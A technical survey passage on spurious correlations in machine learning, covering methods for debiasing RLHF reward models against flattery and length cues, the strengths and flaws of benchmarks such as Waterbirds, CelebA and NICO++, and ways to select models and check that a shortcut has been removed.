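*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each prompt and answer come from hidden variables, some spurious and some not, and examines when the data determine the non-spurious ones. This depends on whether a *surrogate* S is available, an observed variable that stands for the spurious attribute, such as length. S plays a similar role to the auxiliary variables discussed earlier.

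With a surrogate S, the non-spurious variables are defined as all those independent of S. Theorem 1 assumes that the text is an invertible function of the hidden variables, and that every event involving the spurious variables has a different probability under at least two values of S. A model that fits the joint distribution of text and surrogate then recovers the non-spurious variables as a block, up to an invertible transformation. Ng and colleagues claim that S needs only two values, compared with 2n + 1 for n spurious variables in an earlier result.

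The variability assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Let quality q have a standard normal distribution, and let b be 1 for flattering answers and −1 for neutral ones, independently of q. Suppose S affects only how common flattery is. The product bq then has a standard normal distribution for every value of S, even though it depends on flattery. A model could output bq as the supposedly non-spurious variable and b as the spurious one without losing any information, and no test of independence from S would reveal the problem. The assumption excludes this example because bq > 0 has probability one half for every value of S. A similar construction exists for any continuous quality variable that is independent of the spurious ones, so the theorem does not cover these cases. A network might still avoid such a scrambled feature because networks tend to learn simpler ones.

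As with the penalty in MIMM-X, independence is the wrong target when the spurious correlation is strong. If good answers tend to be longer, a representation with no information about length must lose some information about quality.

When there is no surrogate, Ng and colleagues use differences between labellers. If one labeller's reward depends on hidden variables 1 to 4 and another's depends on variables 3 to 5, the two rewards share only variables 3 and 4. They prove in Theorem 2 that such a shared block is identifiable if each reward is a linear function of a subset of the hidden variables plus noise, and if the hidden variables and the labellers' weights vary enough. With n hidden variables, the theorem requires n linearly independent sets of weights, which in practice means at least n labellers with different priorities.

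The shared block consists of the non-spurious variables only if two further conditions hold. First, every labeller must care about all of those variables. If one labeller ignores politeness, for example, the method will drop politeness. Second, no spurious variable may influence every labeller. If all labellers like long answers, the method will treat length as part of quality. The dataset must also record which labeller provided each label.

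The experiments test only the case with a surrogate. The method, CARD, trains an encoder that splits each text into two blocks. One penalty makes the first block independent of S, and another makes both blocks together sufficient to reconstruct the text. The reward model uses only the first block. On synthetic data, the first block and the true variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83.

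In the flattery test, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers when the user's suggestion was correct and to 20% of the rejected ones when it was wrong. In the other test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then varied these correlations in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Flattery | Colour and size |
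|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Penalty on dependence on the named feature | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD is the only trained model clearly above chance in both tests, but with an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.63 it still gets more than a third of the pairs wrong. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used only CARD's spurious block reached 0.53, so the representation the reward model needs accounts for only part of the difference.

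### Separating the factors without a surrogate

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, need neither a surrogate nor labeller identities. Their method, CausalRM, compresses the language model's representation of an answer into a "causal" block with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" block with 512. Training combines four kinds of loss:

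- The causal block alone has to predict which answer people preferred.
- A second predictor tries to do the same from the non-causal block, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- The two blocks together have to reconstruct the original representation.
- A penalty on each block limits how much information it can carry.

As with causal attention for graphs, these losses reward the causal block for including any feature that predicts the training labels, whether that feature is quality or flattery. The limit on information would exclude flattery if the block already captured quality perfectly, but quality is hard to judge, so flattery still adds information that helps predict the labels.

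Yang and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem. It assumes that there are several environments that change only the spurious variables, that the learned causal block has the same distribution in all of them, and that this block contains exactly the information needed to predict the reward. But CausalRM has no environment labels, and none of its losses forces the causal block to have the same distribution across environments. The theorem also uses nearly the same variability assumption as Ng and colleagues, which fails in the same example. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not explain why CausalRM's training procedure should find a correct representation.

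CausalRM nevertheless did better than methods for which the spurious feature was specified. The strongest of these penalizes dependence on that feature, as in the comparison by Ng and colleagues. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer higher. For the dialogue tests, Yang and colleagues added a stock phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones.

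| Test | Ordinary reward model | Penalty on the named feature | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other benchmarks | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue with the stock phrase, same source | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with the stock phrase, other benchmarks | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

In the dialogue tests, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers, so it no longer helped identify the preferred answer, but it did not point to the wrong one either. Reversing the correlation would have made the test harder. Real flattery is also more varied than a single fixed phrase.

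In mathematics, the baseline models gave longer answers lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias. When Yang and colleagues grouped correct answers by length, CausalRM's average reward had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the groups, compared with 0.09 for the length penalty. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems from the training source, against 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. Training with an earlier method, InfoRM, lowered the figure to 48.0%, because the language model increasingly failed to give a final answer in the required format.

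It is unclear which part of CausalRM is responsible. Removing the second predictor lowered accuracy on the dialogue test from 70.6% to 67.3%, and removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. Using a single block gave 66.8%, but all the scores for this version are identical to those of InfoRM, which limits information 100 times as strongly. The lower accuracy may therefore come from a stronger limit as well as from using a single block.

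The most direct evidence that CausalRM responds to quality comes from edited mathematical solutions. Yang and colleagues replaced the correct final answer with a wrong one and left everything else unchanged. CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. When they instead corrected a wrong final answer, CausalRM raised the reward in 86.6% of cases and the ordinary model in 63.7%.

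## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

In a benchmark for spurious correlations, a model is trained on data where some attribute usually accompanies the label, then tested on data where it often doesn't. Benchmarks differ in how the correlation arose, how rare the exceptions are and how they count toward the score, so a good result on one may not predict a good result on another.

### What the main benchmarks contain

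Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs with pixel-level masks and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure accuracy on.

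CelebA and MultiNLI contain correlations that nobody added deliberately. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the rarest group is blond men. The MultiNLI task is natural language inference, and negation often accompanies contradiction in its sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues count a pair as negated if its second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The rarest group is negated pairs labeled as entailment.

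The CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. With eight identities and two classes, there are 16 groups. Papers use different versions of the dataset, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, uses about 244,000 comments in total, and the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training set. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) lists 448,000 comments and a smallest group of 0.37%.

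Spawrious (Lynch et al., 2023) consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In some versions each breed goes with one background, and in others a set of breeds goes with a set of backgrounds.

How often the attribute accompanies the label is only part of what makes a correlation harmful. A network that receives only grey images can't use colour, however well colour predicts the label. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, therefore measure the effect of the correlation on an actual model:

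$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}}\mid X_{\text{wg}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}}\mid X_{\text{wg}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here X_wg and Y_wg are the test inputs and labels of the worst group, and M_ERM is an ordinarily trained model. M_RW is the same model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. K is large when reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable. If K is an average per example, as seems likely from its size, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label by about 3.7.

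A low K can mean either that the correlation does little harm or that reweighting failed to remove the harm. In NICO++, some groups have no training images to reweight.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | K | Rarest training group | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 1.32 | 56 of 4,795 | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 2.39 | 1,387 of 162,770 | Worst-group accuracy |
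| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words | −0.15 | 1,521 of 206,175 | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 1.00 | 1,003 of 148,304 | Worst-group accuracy |
| NICO | 19 animals and vehicles | Context | – | Depends on the split | Accuracy in unseen contexts |
| NICO++ | 60 object classes | Context | −0.47 | 0 of 62,657 | Worst-group or average accuracy |
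| ImageNet-9 (Backgrounds Challenge) | Nine broad classes | Background | −0.01 | No groups | Background gap |
| ImageNet-9 (texture clusters) | Nine broad classes | Texture | – | No fixed groups | Average over textures and classes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet classes | Mixed | – | Test images only | Accuracy |
| Spawrious | Four dog breeds | Background | – | Depends on the version | Accuracy on changed backgrounds |

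K for the text datasets comes from BERT and for the image datasets from a ResNet-50, so it is comparable only within each kind.

### NICO has no standard test

NICO contains about 25,000 images in 188 contexts, with nine or ten contexts for each class. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019), which introduced the dataset, leaves users to choose which contexts to train on and which to test on.

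The selection Wang and colleagues made for CaaM uses dogs and cats to test background reliance. Dogs appear most often on grass in the training set and cats most often on snow, while cats on grass and dogs on snow appear only in the test set, so a network that relies on the ground will confuse the two animals. For bears, however, the training contexts include "black" and "brown" and the unseen ones include "white". This tests whether the network recognises a bear of a new colour, which has little to do with its surroundings.

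Such cases are common because NICO's contexts include colours, actions and shapes as well as scenes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that few of the contexts represent distinct environments, and splits the animal images by colour instead. *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification* holds out three, five or seven contexts per class. Published ResNet-18 accuracies on NICO range from about 42% to 80%, partly because the tests differ and partly because the pretraining does.

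### Two datasets called ImageNet-9

Two different datasets are called ImageNet-9, each with nine broad classes taken from ImageNet. The one used in the Backgrounds Challenge comes from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), and its classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The one with texture clusters comes from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), which proposed ReBias, and its classes include cat, monkey, turtle and crab. CaaM's results averaged over texture clusters use the same kind of evaluation as the ReBias paper.

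Xiao and colleagues cut out each object and paste it onto the background of another image. The *background gap* is a model's accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus its accuracy with backgrounds from a random class. For a ResNet-50 trained on an enlarged version of their dataset, the two accuracies are 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet has a gap of 6.0 points. They checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger training set explained the smaller gap and found no evidence for either.

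The ReBias paper instead groups images by low-level visual features into nine clusters that stand for textures. It computes accuracy for each combination of texture and class with more than ten images, then averages the results. Unusual textures lower accuracy only slightly. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 90.8% on the normal validation set and 88.8% on this average. ReBias raises the average to 90.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. According to the paper's appendix, changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamP adds 1.8 points, about as much as ReBias itself.

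*RC2020 Report* (2021), a replication study, adds that the ReBias paper doesn't rule out texture differences within a cluster or explain why there are nine clusters. CaaM scores 0.9 points higher on this measure with learned splits than with given ones, but because of these problems, the difference is weak evidence that learned splits are better.

Papers often report ImageNet-A scores alongside these results. ImageNet-A consists of web images that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified. For example, the network classified a bee on a hummingbird feeder as a hummingbird. Since nobody labelled the cause of each error, a higher score could reflect less reliance on backgrounds or an improvement on some other weakness of that ResNet-50. The ReBias paper therefore calls it an indirect signal.

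### How a model can score both 95% and 60%

Suppose that a test set of 1,000 birds has the same imbalance as the training data, and a model gets these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

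The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 60%. If we replace this test set with one that has 250 images per group, and accuracy within each group stays the same, average accuracy falls to 83.9%. Worst-group accuracy remains 60% because it doesn't depend on group sizes.

Balancing makes the worst-group figure more precise. With 50 images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 6.9 points, so the true value could easily be 50% or 70%. With 250 images, the standard error is 3.1 points.

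Average accuracies on Waterbirds need careful reading because the test set is partly balanced. Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy in each group, then weight the groups by their shares of the training set. In the example, this would turn 83.9% back into 95%. Their ERM average of 97.3% uses this weighting. A paper that instead reports the share of test images classified correctly will show a lower average for the same model.

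Worst-group accuracy also doesn't account for false positives. Suppose a new method labels more images as waterbirds. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% for waterbirds on land but falls from 98% to 94% for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rises 20 points and average accuracy falls only one, but *precision*, the share of images labeled as waterbirds that really are waterbirds, falls from 95.5% to 91.5%. Yang and colleagues found that, across many trained models, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. They consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where false positives matter.

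### Planted attributes and pasted backgrounds

Waterbirds has one planted attribute with two values, so a method can do well by handling only that attribute. For example, last-layer retraining with group labels (DFR) lost about 8 points when Venkataramani and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar backgrounds.

Bell and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in published results, where Waterbirds and NICO++ rank methods in nearly opposite orders. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, is the second worst on NICO++. But in the main results of *Change is Hard*, where no method had group labels, DFR comes first on both, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. The choice of benchmark clearly matters, but because this disagreement isn't stable, it can't show which kinds of method fail on natural images.

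Pasting can also lower accuracy by itself. Xiao and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on objects pasted onto another background of the same class, and 76.3% on objects pasted onto a background from a random class. Pasting therefore lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and changing the background's class lowered it by another 6.0. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would have attributed the whole 19.9-point fall to the background.

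Waterbirds partly avoids this problem because its training images are pasted too, but that doesn't help a network trained on ordinary photographs and then tested on Waterbirds.

### Pretraining that has already covered the classes

Most networks tested on these benchmarks start from pretrained weights, and the pretraining data usually contain similar objects in many settings. A high score may therefore come more from pretraining than from the method under test. *Change is Hard* reports consistent gains in worst-group accuracy as the pretraining data grow from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K and then to the larger SWAG collection.

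Larger collections also contain more varied backgrounds, so familiarity with the classes may not be the cause. Either way, a comparison is fair only if every method starts from the same weights.

### Small groups make noisy scores

Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set. If they are as rare among the 19,962 test images, the worst-group score is computed from about 170 images and has a standard error of 2.4 points at an accuracy of 89%. The rarest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training images, but more than ten times as many test images because the test set is balanced. Its standard error is about one point at an accuracy of 93%.

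NICO++ is much noisier. Its 60 classes and six contexts divide 17,483 test images into 360 groups, an average of 49 images each. In *Change is Hard*, two methods score 33.3% on the worst group in all three runs, and another scores 25.0% in all three. A worst group of about 12 test images would explain these scores, and a single image would then change the score by about eight points.

Taking the minimum over many small groups also biases the score downwards. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 360 groups, with 49 test images per group. By chance alone, the worst group will typically score a little over 60%. More images per group would raise the score without any change to the model.

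Sagawa and colleagues warn that validation is also easier on Waterbirds than in practice. If a validation set of 1,199 images were as imbalanced as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to tune a method reliably.

### A fixed idea of what is causal

The designers of these benchmarks decided which feature is spurious, so a method that makes the same assumption has an advantage. For example, cropping to the foreground helps on Waterbirds because the label depends only on the bird. EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST but fails on MCOLOR, which shows how large this kind of advantage can be.

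Ignoring the background also doesn't always help. Xiao and colleagues estimate that ordinary networks need the background to classify about 35% of their test images correctly. A network they trained on images with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on such images but less accurate on the original images, so the ordinary network would be the better choice for photographs like the originals. Bell and colleagues likewise caution that a benchmark's definition of a spurious correlation may not suit every context.

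They also object to CelebA in particular. Its gender attribute is binary and comes from an outside annotator, which they argue reinforces views that can harm non-binary and gender nonconforming people. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use CelebA as a benchmark.

### Vision-language models and several attributes

Researchers can't skew the pretraining data of a large vision-language model, which answers questions about images, in order to test it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes:

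1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one kind of error, a model sees an umbrella and answers that it is raining although the sun is shining.
3. An image generator produced ten pictures with the spurious feature and ten without it for each case.
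4. A case stayed in the benchmark if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present.

SpuriVerse covers 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten generated ones that contain the spurious feature. The most common kinds involve a visually dominant object that draws attention away from the right answer (37%) and objects that often appear together (33%).

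| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below chance on the original images. This is partly because the benchmark includes only original images that GPT-4o had got wrong, which also helps explain why GPT-4o has one of the two lowest scores. The generated images give a fairer comparison, though they are simpler. The scores cover models available by the first half of 2025, so they don't show how well the best current systems do.

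A correlation can pass the 30-point filter by chance because each accuracy is measured on only ten images. If a model's true accuracy is 70% both with and without the feature, it still has about an 11% chance of showing such a difference. With three models that err independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 30%. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore have little real effect.

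Telling GPT-4o to watch for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images for some of the correlations raised its accuracy on other correlations from 35.2% to 78.4%. But only about 25 original images remained for this test, and the model's overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on spurious correlations for part of their ordinary accuracy.

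SpuriVerse contains many correlations, but usually tests one at a time. UrbanCars combines two in the same picture, since the background and a second object both usually match the type of car. Chew and Wang's attention module scored 89.7% on the minority groups in UrbanCars, the best result in their comparison. CivilComments, a text dataset, involves eight identities, but worst-group accuracy only reflects the one where the model does worst.

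### Which benchmarks still separate methods

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark's ranking of methods should agree best with the rankings from benchmarks that have a similar K. The Backgrounds Challenge dataset fails all three when scored by worst-group accuracy, and the standard deviation of its scores across methods is only 2.2 points. They didn't test the background gap, so these results don't count against it.

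MultiNLI passes the first two tests but fails the third. The third result is less certain because that test compares values of K across datasets, and Bell and colleagues themselves say that values from BERT and from a ResNet can't be compared. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in their study.

Even when scores vary widely across all methods, the best methods can be tied. The table lists the spread for each benchmark, along with a high published score and a rough standard error for that score. For every benchmark except Waterbirds, the standard error assumes that the worst group is the rarest one and that it is as rare in the test set as in the training set.

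| Benchmark | Spread across methods | High worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.3 points | 93.1% (ProME, 2026) | 1 point |
| CelebA | 13.9 points | 89.3% (ProME, 2026) | 2.4 points |
| CivilComments | 8.1 points | 78.7% (ProME, 2026) | 2 points |
| MultiNLI | 10.9 points | 77.7% (group DRO, 2019) | 1.4 points |

Waterbirds scores still show whether a method works, but they no longer separate the leading methods, several of which score between 92% and 93%. CelebA has a similar problem, with a larger error. CivilComments and MultiNLI leave more room for improvement. Spawrious may not, at least in the version Chew and Wang used, where their module reached 98.6% on minority groups.

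The best score on NICO++ in *Change is Hard* is 38.0%, so this benchmark also leaves plenty of room for improvement. However, its worst-group scores are too noisy to rank methods.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This requires group labels, and the evidence for it is mixed and weaker than the evidence for excluding invalid benchmarks. Choosing this way gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but it averaged 71.8% over all eight, compared with 72.3% for the method with the best average on valid benchmarks and 71.5% for the method with the best average on all benchmarks.

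### A small set to use

Waterbirds is a good first image benchmark because it is small and nearly every method has a published score on it. Anyone proposing a method should run ERM and DFR from the same pretrained weights and ignore differences of a point or two. The background gap is a useful second measure because it shows directly whether changing the background changes the predictions. It should be reported with accuracy on the original images, to show how much accuracy the method loses.

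NICO++ adds natural photographs and combinations absent from training. Averaging accuracy over all groups, or over all unseen combinations, keeps the score from depending on a dozen images. Colored MNIST and MCOLOR take little computing time and together show whether a method always prefers shape to colour. CelebA is worth running only to reproduce an older result, because of the objection to its gender labels and the few blond men in its test set.

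For text, CivilComments is the best single choice. It passes the three tests of Bell and colleagues, involves several identities, and leaves room for methods to improve their scores. A report should state which version it used and give precision along with worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a useful addition for methods that erase features, because if a method erases the meaning of "not", the model will also lose accuracy on ordinary contradictions.

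## Selecting a model and checking that the spurious feature is gone

All of these methods have settings to choose, such as the number of epochs, the penalty weight or the checkpoint to keep. For many methods, researchers choose these settings using group-labelled validation data, and accuracy can fall a lot without those labels. When Pezeshki and colleagues withheld the labels, EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 14 points below its published score on Waterbirds and at least 36 points below on CelebA, which was lower than ordinary training on both datasets. The two sets of scores come from different papers, so other differences in training may explain part of the loss.

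### Selection rules that need no group labels

The default is to keep the model with the highest average validation accuracy. This is unsafe when the validation images come from the same source as the training images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a network trained to detect breast cancer metastases classified 99.0% of its validation images correctly, but only 9.2% of the worst group in the test set.

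Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Change is Hard* that selecting the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class works surprisingly well and requires only class labels. But this reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut hurts one class more than the other. Suppose a model classifies landbirds and waterbirds by background alone. If 98% of the birds in each class are on their usual background, the model is 98% accurate on both classes and the shortcut goes undetected. If landbirds are split evenly between land and water, the model gets only half of them right, and this low accuracy rules it out.

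Benchmarks can make model-selection rules look better than they are. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a model that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 50% and be easy to reject. If the validation data had the same imbalance as the training data, that model's average accuracy would be high.

If the data come with recorded environments, one can train with each environment left out in turn and keep the settings that do best on the environments left out. This is one of the selection rules in DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021. Some methods also produce their own signal for choosing settings, such as the number of labels that XRM's twin networks change. Standardized comparisons like DomainBed and *Change is Hard* have sometimes found that ordinary training does as well as methods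 designed to improve on it.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, who published the reproducibility study in April 2026, wanted to know how correction methods perform when the exceptions are very rare in the validation set too. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
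| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain metastases? | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets have two versions each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual value of the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly between the two values. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real dataset of 1,507 images, used unmodified.

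For each of the nine datasets, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch and then tried to correct it with five methods. Group DRO and last-layer retraining (DFR) need group labels. So do two methods that begin by finding a direction v for the spurious feature in the network's activations, usually the difference between the average activations with and without the feature:

- **P-ClArC** replaces each activation a with a − vvᵀ(a − z), where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the feature. Every image then has the same value along v.
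- **RR-ClArC** leaves the activations alone and adds the penalty λ(∇ₐf · v)² to the loss, which is large when a small step along v would change the output f.

The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), uses a generative model to edit each image slightly until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If the edit made the watermark bolder but did not change the mouth, the teacher rejects the new label, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This creates the missing exceptions to the spurious correlation without group labels.

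The "Uncorrected" column shows each network's average accuracy over the four test-set groups, in percent. The other columns show how much each method changed that accuracy, in percentage points. The methods that need group labels used the true labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
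|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
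| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean | 64.7 | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | +13.6 | +26.1 | +25.7 | +38.3 | +41.2 |

CFKD comes first on six of the nine datasets, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher network trained on a balanced version of the data. This network stood in for a human expert, who would have to judge about 4,000 images per dataset, four edited versions of each of 1,000 originals. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

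DFR's last place is weak evidence of how well it works as people normally use it. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, usually eight per group. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before retraining. DFR gained 10 points there and came second.

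### Failures of labelling and selection

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters explanation heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for. Even then, SpRAy assigned 30 faces to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. On Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images, and on CelebA Blond it grouped faces by background colour. These may be real spurious features, but the experiment was designed to correct different ones.

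Choosing settings was just as difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, one lucky prediction raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the four-group average by 12.5. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 30% has a 9% chance of getting both images right, so on average four or five out of 50 equally bad settings would score 100% on that group.

Wrong group labels made this worse. With SpRAy labels on the symmetric smiling data, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 highest-ranked candidates would have scored about as well as the model chosen with true labels (68.7%). On Follicles, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected network. Methods with fewer settings, such as group DRO, had fewer candidates that could score well by chance.

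CFKD selects models by *feedback accuracy*, the share of edited images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure needs no group labels, but it depends on the edits. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason by looking at the edited tissue images, which is a serious limitation in a field where few people can judge such images.

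### Accuracy on rare groups

After selecting a model, one should test it on images that were not used to select it, starting with the rare groups. If 5% of the images have a conflicting background, a person who looks through 800 of them will find about 40. If the model classifies 36 of those correctly, its estimated accuracy on this group is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 96%. That is precise enough to rule out a model that simply follows the background, but not to rank two good methods.

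High accuracy here shows that the model usually gets the class right when the known cue is misleading, but the model may still use the cue. For example, a model might compute the score 2b + 0.5g, where b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is 1 for water and −1 for land, and predict "waterbird" when the score is positive. This model classifies all four groups perfectly. But if blur in a photograph of a waterbird reduces b to 0.2, the score is 0.9 on water and −0.1 on land, so the prediction depends on the background.

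A constructed test set can overstate how much a model relies on a shortcut, because its examples may also be difficult for other reasons. Joshi, Pan and He tested whether language models treat a high word overlap between two sentences as proof that one follows from the other. On pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in the HANS test set but 93.6% in ordinary MNLI data. The HANS pairs also require understanding passives and words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI.

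### Swapping the background

A more direct test is to keep the bird, replace the background and count how many predictions change. Accuracy alone can hide the effect. If the swap corrects 10% of the predictions and spoils another 10%, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the predictions depend on the background. Changes in probability also matter, because the background can affect the probability without changing the predicted class. For a clear photograph of a waterbird, the model above gives the waterbird class a probability of 0.92 on water and 0.82 on land (if a logistic function turns scores into probabilities).

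As with the background gap, each bird should also be pasted onto a different background of its usual kind, to separate the effect of the background from the effect of editing the image.

If neither the predicted classes nor the probabilities change, the tested backgrounds do not affect the model's output for those birds. The test does not cover other backgrounds or spurious features of the bird itself, such as its brightness. A model that gives every image the same output also passes, so the test is meaningful only if the model is also accurate.

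The test is wrong for features that the label depends on, because changing them, for example by replacing "not" with "also", should change a model's prediction. Joshi, Pan and He suggest keeping such a word fixed and varying the rest of the sentence, to see whether the word alone is enough to produce the prediction. However, their HANS result shows that the new context brings its own difficulties.

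### Why a sharper attention map is not proof

An attention heatmap can cover the bird even when the model still uses the background, because a region's contribution depends on its feature value as well as its attention weight. If the bird has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0.1, it contributes 0.09, while a background with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. CaaM's highlighted areas fall inside the object boxes more often than those of ordinary attention, but that alone doesn't show that the model has stopped using the background.

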